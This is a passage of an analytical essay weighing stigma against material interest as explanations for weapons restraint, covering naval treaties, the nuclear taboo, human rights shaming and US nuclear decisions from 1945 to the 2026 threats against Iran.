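If material interest decides, a weapon's reputation should matter less than how easily rivals can count it. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which carried no special stigma, because a battleship took years to build in plain sight. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that almost every technology with both civilian and military uses poses the same problem. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks were, which its First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Cheating on the naval treaty is a problem for this account, because Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman can answer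 only that small excesses in tonnage hardly affected the balance of power.

Their model also implies that a complete ban is harder to secure than a ceiling. A few hidden weapons matter little if each side openly owns a hundred, but they could be decisive if everyone else has none. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger similarly expects monitoring to pose a greater security problem for countries with small nuclear forces. Campaigns that stigmatise a weapon usually demand a complete ban, the kind of agreement that rivals find hardest to trust.

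Realists also expect bans to cover weapons of low value, and poison gas is their standard example. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, scoffs at the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". To test the realist claim, researchers have to establish what a weapon was worth before the ban. Otherwise a realist can treat any ban as evidence that the weapon was useless.

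Finally, if material interest decides, restraint should fail when the stakes rise. In *Deterrence, Norms, and the Uncomfortable Realities of a New Nuclear Age*, the defence analyst Brown (2020) argues that states keep arms treaties while it suits them and abandon them when conditions change, as the United States did with the treaty on missile defences. Brown accepts that a nuclear taboo exists and that fear of moral and political consequences has discouraged nuclear use. But he doubts that the taboo would hold if a nuclear state's survival were in danger, or if a small strike on a country without nuclear weapons seemed likely to bring a quick victory.

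If only the scale of destruction has held leaders back, less destructive weapons should also make nuclear use more likely. Goddard and Larkin report an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with existing missiles would kill three to four million people, while a strike with precise, low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700. The credibility version of deterrence predicts the opposite effect on nuclear use, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe and so deters better. The material view therefore makes no single prediction, and its supporters should say in advance which version they hold.

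### Who decides that a cost is unacceptable

The constructivists' complaint that deterrence theory takes for granted which consequences are "unacceptable" is especially strong for poison gas. Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation with gas should have restrained governments in the Second World War more than fear of firebombing or of submarine attacks on civilian ships. Those methods were also horrible, and the enemy could retaliate in kind, but governments used them anyway. If gas frightened leaders more because people had already set it apart as illegitimate, then stigma helped produce the fear that realists offer as an alternative explanation.

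A realist can reply that every theory starts from some assumptions. Economists can predict that people will buy less coffee when the price rises without knowing why people like coffee. In the same way, a realist can take leaders' fears as given and predict how their conduct will change with the military balance. And nobody needs a norm to explain why leaders fear the largest threats, such as the loss of a capital city.

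This works well for nuclear war between the superpowers, but less well for gas or a single small nuclear weapon, where the physical damage may be no worse than that of methods leaders accept. It may also be enough to predict next year's decisions without explaining where leaders' fear came from, but judging whether stigma changed a decision requires knowing the source of that fear. If leaders feared gas only because of its stigma, and would have used it without that fear, then the stigma was decisive, even if all their memoranda discussed only retaliation.

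Realists can still argue that the stigma itself came from power, because strong states condemn the weapons that threaten their advantages. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, allow for such strategic use of norms, but Goddard adds that even the most calculating leader has to act within what others consider legitimate and faces consequences for going outside it. A strong state that promotes a stigma for selfish reasons may later find that it applies to a weapon the state wants to use.

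## The case that stigma works only under certain conditions

Some scholars ask when stigma changes what a state does. They think it is a mistake to treat stigma and self-interest as competing explanations, because a government can want a good reputation for the same practical reasons it wants allies. They also note that condemnation that restrains one government may provoke another.

### Reputation as an interest

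T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, agrees with Tannenwald that deterrence alone cannot explain why nuclear powers did not use nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. But he doubts that a taboo explains it. In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), he points out that taboos forbid people even to discuss breaking them, whereas nuclear states have military strategies that call for using nuclear weapons in some circumstances and have considered using them in many crises. His book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) instead describes non-use as a tradition, a practice that states have followed for so long that they feel some obligation to continue it.

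In Paul's account, the tradition of not using nuclear weapons began with their destructive effects. Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s showed leaders how terrible and unpredictable a nuclear attack would be. They concluded that using the bomb against a non-nuclear enemy would make a state look bad, mislead others about its intentions and set a dangerous precedent. They deterred themselves to avoid this damage to their reputation, and each decision to hold back then became part of the reason for the next one.

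Paul treats reputation as the main cause, and thinks moral feeling matters to the extent that it affects reputation. Scientists, peace movements and leaders of developing countries argued against nuclear use, which made it more damaging to a state's reputation. The tradition of non-use was also useful to the superpowers, because it helped them discourage other countries from building the bomb. Paul therefore calls it a partly "invented tradition" that lent legitimacy to the major powers' nuclear monopoly.

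Reputation in this sense includes social harms, such as a bad image, and material harms, such as a bad precedent. Much of the alarm about intentions is also material, because neighbours would fear a state that had just used a nuclear weapon even if nobody thought the act wrong. So even if Paul is right about why leaders held back, his explanation does not show how much of their restraint was due to stigma.

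A tradition is also easier to abandon than a taboo. Paul thinks nuclear states can change the tradition if circumstances compel them to. In 2010 he warned that the United States, Russia, Britain and France were already widening the conditions for nuclear use to cover "rogue" states and terrorist groups.

Egypt's leaders seem to have thought Israel's nuclear restraint was conditional when they attacked in 1973. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul 1995) reports that they did not expect Israel to use nuclear weapons to defend the occupied Sinai, but thought it might if they threatened Tel Aviv or the Israeli heartland. They planned a limited attack. It is hard to know how much the nuclear danger influenced that plan, because Egypt's chief of staff, General Shazly, later wrote that the country's forces were too weak for anything larger.

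### What small nuclear weapons would change

Goddard and Larkin think the usual contrast between self-interest and morality hides disagreements within each camp. They separate two versions of deterrence, one based on the harm retaliation would do and the other on the credibility of threats. They also distinguish three ways moral ideas could restrain leaders. Under a taboo, any nuclear use is wrong. Under a norm of civilian protection, it is wrong because it kills civilians indiscriminately. Under what they call contestation, several norms conflict, and what leaders do depends on whose argument about those norms prevails.

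All five explanations can account for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, but they make different predictions about precise, low-yield nuclear weapons. The American B61-12 bomb has a lowest yield setting of 0.3 kilotons, and half of the bombs dropped might land within five metres of the target. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, has a yield of 300 kilotons, and the distance within which half of its warheads would land is 120 to 200 metres.

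| What restrains leaders | Expected effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | Nuclear use may become more likely, because a small strike might provoke a small reply or none |
| Credibility of threats | Nuclear use may become less likely, because enemies find threats to use small weapons easier to believe |
| Taboo | No change |
| Civilian protection | Nuclear use may become more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
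| Contestation | Nuclear use may become more or less likely, depending on which argument prevails |

The nuclear taboo and the norm of protecting civilians lead to different predictions about small nuclear weapons. If the stigma attaches to anything nuclear, a strike draws the same condemnation however small the bomb. If it attaches to killing civilians, as some surveys of the public suggest, a strike draws less condemnation when fewer deaths are expected. Goddard and Larkin warn that even a precise nuclear weapon would kill a great many people in a city, and that radiation and fire are hard to predict anywhere. But leaders act on the death toll they expect, which may be too low.

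People who contest a stigma may turn campaigners' arguments into a case for more precise weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted the 2017 treaty banning them, calls them the most "indiscriminate weapons ever created". Supporters of precise weapons can reply that theirs do discriminate. In the 1980s, Catholic bishops condemned deterrence for relying on "mass slaughter", and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that there were moral grounds for building more precise nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin cite research showing that drones and precise missiles similarly weakened the norm against assassination, because officials could present "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared civilians.

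Contestation may well be the most realistic of the five explanations, but it is also the hardest to test because it is compatible with any outcome. Testing it properly would require predicting which argument will persuade which audience. Goddard and Larkin suggest studying how officials justify their choices in war games. Some war games have already shown that the availability of small, precise weapons might affect decisions to use nuclear weapons.

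### Who does the condemning

Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, agree with the common complaint that governments use the UN's human rights bodies to attack their rivals and protect their friends, but they argue that political ties also give some criticism its force. A government expects its rivals to condemn it and can dismiss their criticism as malice. A friend who criticises risks a useful relationship, which suggests that the friend really objects. A government that relies on that friend for weapons or diplomatic support has a reason to listen.

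Terman and Voeten tested this on the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. Any UN member can make recommendations, and the government under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. The data cover 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, which began in 2008. They graded the recommendations on a three-point scale of severity, from praise and minor requests to demands for a change in behaviour. Governments accepted 96 per cent of the mildest and 56 per cent of the most severe.

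For each pair of countries, the researchers recorded how similarly the two voted at the UN, whether they had a military alliance, and whether one supplied the other with arms or aid. They then compared recommendations of equal severity on the same kind of issue. They also accounted for the fact that some countries consistently criticise more than others, and some consistently accept more of the recommendations they receive.

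Friendly governments were indeed gentler. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, 64 governments spoke and more than 50 of them congratulated it on its record. But governments were more likely to accept recommendations from friends. The likelihood rose by about 6 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the critic's UN voting was closer to their own, and by 8 points for the most severe recommendations. Governments were also 5 to 6 points more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers, while the results for alliances and aid were mixed.

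These effects are modest, and they concern promises rather than conduct. Terman and Voeten cite a count in which governments had, within two and a half years, at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted, against 19 per cent of the others. But governments probably accept the recommendations they already mean to follow. Friendly governments may also choose criticisms they know the other government can tolerate. And a state that gives up a useful weapon usually sacrifices more than one that accepts a recommendation in Geneva.

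Terman and Voeten think governments listen to friends to protect those relationships, and they explicitly reject the constructivist idea that these reviews socialise states into shared norms. The effect is still not purely material, because an arms supplier that cancels a contract out of disgust is imposing a social cost.

Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) adds survey experiments and case studies to the cross-national data. She concludes that friends and allies are the most effective critics but are often reluctant to impose real penalties, while adversaries condemn readily and often make matters worse. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, also by Terman, finds that adversaries are more likely to shame each other over sensitive issues.

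If the same is true of weapons, one of the most sensitive issues, most criticism of a great power will come from the governments it least wants to please. Its allies are better placed to influence it, but many of them need its protection more than it needs their approval. Terman and Voeten expected arms suppliers and aid donors to influence their clients in this way, but not the reverse.

### When condemnation backfires

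Governments also respond to stigma in different ways, and Adler-Nissen describes three. A state can accept the stigma and try to overcome it, as Germany did. It can deny that it is deviant, as Austria did. Or it can take pride in the stigma and consider itself better than its accusers, as Cuba did. Where states disagree about what counts as normal conduct, the accusers may end up looking like the offenders.

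Whether a government denies using a condemned weapon or takes pride in it affects whether stigma can restrain it. A government that denies using gas leaves the norm against gas intact and may have to limit its use to keep the denial plausible. If a government is proud of the weapon, it is attacking the norm, and further condemnation from the same accusers is unlikely to help.

Russia is a recent example of a great power that defied condemnation. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, many states treated it as an aggressor, isolated it diplomatically and imposed sanctions, but it still invaded Ukraine in 2022. *When Stigmatization Fails*, an article on the case, attributes the failure partly to Russia's attempts to turn the stigma back on its accusers. It also argues that the stigma was too weak, because it was hard to keep many states committed to it and to make the loss of status and the material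 costs high enough. That may be correct, but any failure can be explained this way unless someone specifies in advance how strong the stigma needs to be.

Shaming can also backfire. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, uses psychological research to explain how. People draw some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they may take an attack on their country's practices as contempt for themselves. Leaders can then present resistance as defending the nation. If they build lasting movements and institutions around that resistance, the practice becomes harder to change than it was before the shaming. Snyder mentions Uhuru Kenyatta, who won Kenya's presidency while under indictment by the International Criminal Court, on a platform that opposed the court's "imperialism".

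Invented numbers show how this could happen with a weapon. Suppose using it is worth 6 to a government and has a material cost of 7, so the government doesn't use it. A rival then condemns the weapon. Using it would now cost the government 1 in standing abroad, but defying the rival would gain its leaders 3 in support at home. Use is now worth 9 and costs 8, so the government uses the weapon. The social cost is now in effect negative, a possibility the simple test for decisive stigma leaves out.

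Snyder thinks shaming works better when it comes from inside the group or from an outsider the group respects, and when it concerns conduct that people can change. Chinese nationalists campaigned effectively against foot-binding by arguing that it made China look backward to the world. Snyder also cites research finding that foreign boycotts of Israel hurt cosmopolitan Israelis, while committed nationalists ignore them. If policymakers are usually strong nationalists, foreign shaming may have little effect on them and instead hurt the people who least need persuading.

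This argument is about human rights, where the condemned practices often have wide popular support. Few people see criticism of cluster munitions as an attack on their culture, and a state can give up a weapon without changing its character. Campaigns against particular weapons should therefore provoke less backlash than campaigns against practices such as religious customs. Nuclear weapons could be an exception in countries where they are a source of national pride.

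### Six conditions that evidence could refute

These accounts suggest six conditions under which condemnation is most likely to change what a powerful state does with a weapon. In the strictest version of the conditional view, all six are necessary, so a clear case in which stigma was decisive without one of them would show that the missing condition is not necessary.

| Condition | Why it should matter | What would refute it |
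|---|---|---|
| The weapon has moderate military value | A state gives up a useless weapon anyway and accepts disgrace to keep a vital one | Condemnation leads a state to give up a weapon that its commanders considered vital |
| The state has substitutes | It loses less by giving the weapon up | Condemnation leads a state to give up a weapon that did a job nothing else could do |
| Outsiders can see violations | People cannot condemn what they do not know about | A state forgoes a useful weapon that it could have used in secret, and private records show that it did so because of the stigma |
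| There is a clear line | Everyone can tell when a state has crossed it, and exceptions are hard to defend | Stigma restrains a state while governments still disagree about what the norm forbids |
| Domestic critics have power | They can make leaders pay for ignoring disapproval | Foreign condemnation alone changes the policy of rulers who face no organised opposition |
| The state values its critics | It has something to lose by offending them | A state gives up a useful weapon after condemnation that comes only from rivals |

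The condition about military value is partly true by definition, since stigma cannot be decisive for a weapon the state doesn't want. It also overlaps with the condition about substitutes, because a weapon's value depends on what it adds to the alternatives. Researchers who treat a low value and a good substitute as separate evidence for the theory may be counting the same fact twice.

Visibility should matter less to leaders who believe a weapon is wrong, and it can also mislead observers. Schmidt (2025) argues in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* that states under UN human rights monitoring respond strategically, adopting some visible measures to signal that they intend to comply. A government could likewise destroy old shells on camera and keep the newer ones.

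The evidence that powerful domestic critics help stigma work comes mostly from research on human rights. Snyder cites studies which find that shaming works best where local resistance to the government is already strong, but he calls these the easy cases because the government was already under pressure. A better test would be a government that local critics could not get to change course until respected foreigners joined them. Britain's 2008 reversal on cluster munitions may be such a case.

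On a looser version of the conditional view, each condition only makes success more likely. This is more plausible but much harder to refute, because a single counterexample is only weak evidence against it. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and far fewer than 64 weapons have faced a serious campaign. After any failure, a supporter of the theory can probably find a condition that was missing. The best protection against this is to judge whether each condition was met from what people knew at the time, before looking at what the state did.

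Realists would also expect states to give up weapons of limited value that they can replace. To show that stigma has an effect of its own, researchers have to compare stigmatised weapons with ordinary ones that have similar value and equally good substitutes. If governments scrap both kinds at the same rate, a realist can explain the pattern without mentioning stigma.

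## Have nuclear weapons gone unused when they would have been useful?

Tannenwald tested the idea of a nuclear taboo on four American wars against enemies without nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. Her evidence comes from declassified papers, memoirs and interviews. The officials in these sources often talk about disgrace, which counts against the view that only material interest matters. But they also had military reasons for not using nuclear weapons, and in Vietnam and the Gulf those reasons look stronger than her account suggests.

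### Japan, 1945

In 1945 a few scientists and officials had misgivings about dropping the atomic bomb without warning, but they persuaded almost nobody. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of the time. Tannenwald calls the choice almost a non-decision. Officials had long assumed they would use the bomb on Germany if it was ready in time, and when Germany surrendered, they assumed they would use it on Japan. American bombers had already destroyed much of Japan's cities with ordinary bombs. After the war, 80 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombings.

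Her baseline is Japan, where the bomb was useful, the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, no special stigma existed, and the United States used the bomb. But other conditions had also changed by the Korean War. The United States was fighting for limited aims, and the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The contrast between the two wars therefore can't show by itself that stigma kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea.

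The bombing of cities also suggests that restraint may not last. In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) compare the nuclear norm with the earlier norm against strategic bombing and conclude that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think. The comparison is imperfect because the norm against bombing cities was never as well established. Germany, for example, had bombed London in the First World War.

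### Korea, 1950–53

At the end of November 1950, Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force, and the American-led army faced defeat. The Soviet Union could do little to threaten American territory. If military need determined whether states used nuclear weapons, the United States would probably have used them then.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, President Truman's senior military advisers, opposed using atomic bombs in Korea. They thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia when Europe mattered more, and they saw few good targets. They also feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other officers disagreed about the targets. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the field, that there were many "large targets of opportunity". The group also found that almost no troops had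 trained for a nuclear battle. An exercise that autumn confirmed how hard it was to locate massed enemy soldiers in time to bomb them.

Civilian officials worried more about world opinion. One State Department officer wrote in November 1950 that the world would react very differently to atomic and conventional bombing, even if the military results were identical. He said the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Three weeks later, Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using atomic weapons, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Officials from poorer countries complained that the United States would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

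Some of this alarm was fear of attack rather than moral objection. Tannenwald notes that European allies were especially opposed to atomic weapons because they expected to be the battlefield in a superpower war. American officials often wrote simply of "world opinion", which covers both fear and revulsion.

The target that best seemed to require a nuclear weapon was a dam on the Yalu River. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, dropped the largest American conventional bomb on it and barely marked the surface. He reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy it. "Truman refused", recalled Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, years later. Truman, also speaking from memory years later, said of his generals' proposals to bomb Chinese cities that he could not order the slaughter of 25 million people or start a third world war. The first reason is moral, and the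 second is mostly a fear of escalation.

The military assessments may not have been independent of the moral ones. Officers tended to find good targets in Korea if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed using it. Hardly anyone said that the targets were good but that the United States should not use the bomb on them. Tannenwald also suggests that Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed planning for battlefield use before the war, so that by 1950 the army was unready partly for moral reasons. Two generals who had lobbied for nuclear strikes, Kenneth Nichols and James Gavin, blamed moral qualms for the bomb's non-use. Gavin wrote that there had been worthwhile targets "if we had had the moral courage". Their testimony is useful but not impartial, because they had lost the argument and may have preferred to think that their opponents were squeamish.

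### Eisenhower and Dulles against the taboo

By the time Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, some of the material obstacles were gone. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, and the army had smaller nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Eisenhower thought nuclear weapons would be a cheaper way to end the Korean War. His National Security Council discussed the idea seven times that spring, and he suggested the area around Kaesong as a target.

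Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, didn't share the aversion to nuclear weapons, but they repeatedly had to take it into account. On 31 March 1953 they agreed that they would have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". At the same meeting Dulles conceded, in a remark that stayed classified until 1996, that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". In October, in a passage that Paul quotes, he was still saying that "we must manage to remove the taboo". Because both men wanted the taboo gone, their complaints are good evidence that using nuclear weapons would have carried some social penalty. Neither man thought nuclear use was wrong, so the taboo affected them through the threat of lost standing or punishment.

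The Korean case is weaker evidence that the stigma was decisive. On 20 May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks collapsed. American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons. The Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody found out whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan, though he claimed in his memoirs that he would have. Tannenwald concludes only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to nuclear weapons and allowed time for other things to happen.

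She also found little sign that officials in this period worried about setting a precedent, so concern about precedent doesn't seem to explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea. It may have become important later, when more countries were close to having the bomb.

### Vietnam

Vietnam looks like the strongest evidence for the taboo. The United States had many nuclear weapons but used none of them, even as it lost a long war to a non-nuclear enemy. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, perhaps with fewer deaths than the war caused. He said fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered "very little, if at all".

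The officials who ran the Vietnam War seem to have dismissed using nuclear weapons early. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said that he "could not imagine a case where they would be considered". Rusk, by then secretary of state, objected to the fallout, the political consequences and above all the killing of civilians. A 1967 White House memorandum listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with low-yield nuclear weapons, which the author called "virtually unthinkable".

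Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the American military, came close to testing whether opposition to nuclear weapons depends on their label or their effects. In 1965 he described some hypothetical weapons to planners at the State Department. In one, a small nuclear explosion above the battlefield would fire metal projectiles that did only conventional damage to the target. In another, the nuclear explosion would happen inside the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that "the act of detonating the explosive in anger" mattered politically, regardless of where the explosion happened or what it did.

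If only material damage mattered, the planners should have been more interested. But they could also have been protecting a convention of the kind Schelling describes, which an exception would have blurred. The story also comes from Cohen's memoirs, and he was an enthusiast whose proposals had failed.

The officials also had stronger material reasons for restraint than their language suggests. They feared that nuclear use in North Vietnam would bring China into the war, although the Joint Chiefs thought this risk lower than the civilians did. In February 1965 George Ball, the under-secretary of state, warned Johnson that a nuclear attack on China would create pressure for Soviet involvement. He also warned, without saying which risk was worse, that it would expose the United States to the charge of using nuclear weapons "against non-whites only".

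In 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours still caused an outcry. President Johnson repeatedly asked his commanders to confirm that conventional forces could hold the base. He clearly did not want to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he never had to because the base held.

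### The JASON study

The main reason for doubting that nuclear weapons would have been useful in Vietnam is a secret study from March 1967, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg wrote it with two other members of JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the American government on defence. They dealt mainly with military effects and found that nuclear weapons could destroy bridges, airfields and large concentrations of troops, but the enemy mostly moved in small groups under forest cover. To replace the conventional bombing campaign against North Vietnam, the United States would have needed about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

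The scientists also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave nuclear weapons to the enemy. American forces depended on a few crowded bases and ports, which were much better nuclear targets than anything the enemy had. The scientists concluded that the United States would gain no decisive advantage from nuclear weapons even if it alone used them, and that it would be seriously harmed if the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own.

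If that is right, using nuclear weapons would have done the United States more material harm than good, which was reason enough to hold back even without stigma. If McNamara and Rusk described their own views honestly, they would have refused to use even an effective weapon. If both are true, either reason alone was enough to prevent nuclear use in Vietnam.

However, the study does not show why officials held back. McNamara had dismissed nuclear weapons more than two years before the scientists wrote it. The scientists were not entirely neutral either. Dyson later recalled that they took up the question after hearing someone with access to the president suggest throwing in a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy guessing. Bundy's more favourable view of the weapons is also partly compatible with the scientists' view, since a weapon can be very good at destroying a bridge and still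 do little to end a war.

### Nixon's exception

Richard Nixon is a better test than McNamara because he had few scruples about nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that included mining harbours, bombing dikes and perhaps using nuclear weapons to close the passes on the enemy's supply route. A separate, even more secret study covered nuclear attacks on the railways to China. Nixon cancelled the operation after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used nuclear weapons if he could have done it secretly, and she counts him among the leaders whom other people's aversion held back.

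That seems plausible, but the protesters opposed the war as a whole and didn't know about the nuclear part of the plan. Nixon dropped the conventional attacks as well as the nuclear ones. In his memoirs he says he had earlier rejected both using nuclear weapons and bombing dikes, because either would have caused an "uproar" at home and abroad. Bombing dikes doesn't require nuclear weapons, so the outrage he feared was at least partly about escalation and mass killing. Nixon's case is decent evidence that public disapproval restrained a president, but weaker evidence of a stigma specific to nuclear weapons.

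### The Gulf, 1991

Tannenwald finds the taboo most developed in the Gulf War. When Defence Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options in October 1990, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him, "You know we're not going to let that genie loose." A senior army planner said a country would "lose the moral high ground" by using "one of those stupid things". In December President George H. W. Bush privately decided that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. His officials still made vague nuclear threats in public, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity".

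Powell's memoirs cast doubt on Tannenwald's claim that a small nuclear weapon would have been useful in the desert. In *My American Journey* (1995), he recalls having a study made for Cheney, which found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division spread out in the desert. He writes that this confirmed any doubts he had about whether nuclear weapons were practical on the battlefield. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces, and using nuclear weapons might have broken up its coalition.

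Tannenwald accepts that the United States did not need nuclear weapons in 1991, but argues that decades of stigma had encouraged it to build the conventional alternatives. She is probably partly right, because Kennedy's advisers did want more conventional options so as to depend less on nuclear ones. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate against a nuclear attack, which was also a good reason to want conventional forces. The precision weapons of 1991 would also have been worth having even without the stigma.

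The war also illustrates what she calls the taboo's permissive effect. Near its end, the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of small nuclear weapons. Its bombing of Iraq's power and water systems indirectly caused many civilian deaths. Officials said they could match the damage of nuclear weapons without the moral drawback, so at least some of them objected to the nuclear label more than to the destruction.

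A supporter of the taboo explanation could say it is suspicious that the material explanation changes from war to war. In 1950 the stockpile was too small, in Vietnam the targets were poor, and in 1991 conventional weapons were good enough, whereas the stigma was present each time. But realists can also give one explanation for all three wars, since none of them threatened the survival of the United States. We cannot tell from the American record which explanation is right, because it includes no case in which the stakes were much higher and the enemy still could not retaliate.

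### Restraint in wargames

Wargames let researchers study higher stakes. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses declassified records of 26 political and military games in which American officials and officers acted out international crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the enemy had them. Pauly considers deterrence, practicality, precedent, reputation and ethics as reasons for this restraint.

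Fear of direct retaliation cannot explain the reluctance to attack a non-nuclear enemy. Most of the other reasons could explain it, but they include material considerations as well as ethical ones. The games do make it less likely that restraint in Korea and Vietnam depended only on who was president. They are limited evidence, though, because the players had no real army to lose and knew that colleagues were watching.

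### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Theorists want a case in which a nuclear power is doing badly against an enemy that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia has come closer to this since invading Ukraine in February 2022 than any recent American government has. Three days into the invasion, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. In September 2022, as Ukraine retook territory, he promised to use all available means to defend Russia and said he was not bluffing. Later that month he said the United States had set a "precedent" by using nuclear weapons against Japan. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using battlefield nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022.

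Russia did not use nuclear weapons even when its army abandoned Kherson in November 2022. The city was the capital of a region that Putin had declared part of Russia weeks earlier. He had said in late October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

Some of the pressure on Putin came from governments he could not dismiss as enemies. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told him in September 2022 that this was not an era of war, and in October India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. In November China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. American officials told CNN in 2024 that they believed Indian and Chinese pressure had helped prevent a nuclear strike. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state at the time, later said there was reason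 to think China had told Russia not to carry one out.

This is what the conditional view predicts, since Russia depended on trade with China and India and so had reason to listen to them. But the evidence that the pressure worked comes mostly from American officials, who were guessing at Russian motives and had an interest in encouraging China to make such statements. Xi spoke publicly only after Putin had said that a strike would be pointless, although China may have spoken privately before then. China also had material reasons to object, because nuclear use in Ukraine might have persuaded Japan or South Korea to build their own nuclear weapons.

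Putin also faced obstacles other than Chinese and Indian disapproval. The United States warned of "catastrophic consequences", and Ukrainian troops were spread along a very long front, so a single small weapon might have achieved little. Without Russian records, nobody can tell whether Putin would have used a nuclear weapon if any one of these obstacles had been missing.

The pressure did less to change Russia's other nuclear policies. In March 2023 Putin and Xi jointly declared that nuclear powers should not station their weapons abroad, and a few days later Putin announced that he would station some in Belarus. In November 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. In August 2026, *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* (Aris, 2026) described Moscow as still escalating its nuclear signalling. If the stigma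 restrains Russia at all, it restrains the use of nuclear weapons much more than threats or deployment.

### The threats against Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. On 7 April President Donald Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight", but agreed to a ceasefire within hours, according to an agency report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Vice President JD Vance had warned during the fighting that the United States might use weapons it had not used before, and the White House denied that he meant nuclear ones. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* that the president's words led people to fear he was considering a nuclear attack.

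When a reporter asked Trump directly on 23 April, he replied, "Why would I use a nuclear weapon?" (Reuters, 2026). He said the United States had already "decimated" Iran by conventional means, and added that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon. The first reason is about military need, and the second sounds like a norm. When the question came up again in late summer, he called it stupid because Iran was already "totally defeated militarily", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. In an October interview he again ruled out nuclear weapons, saying "We don't have to", according to the Grenada Chronicle's *Trump rules out using a nuclear bomb on Iran* (2026).

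When a leader says he doesn't need a weapon, we learn little about what he would do if he did need it. The public statements therefore fit the material view at least as well as the taboo explanation, and there are no private records yet to compare them with. The prompt White House denial in April suggests that officials expected some harm from appearing to threaten a nuclear strike, perhaps disgrace or perhaps just alarm among allies and investors.

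By October the president was also talking about further attacks, including one on Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran is thought to be hiding a nuclear facility under granite. When asked about reports that he might use the "mother of all bombs", which carries about 8,500 kilograms of explosive, he stressed that it was not nuclear but "just an extremely large bomb", and would not say whether he had authorised it. His answer resembles the reasoning of 1991, when ruling out nuclear weapons made other very destructive ones easier to defend.

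### The American search for smaller options

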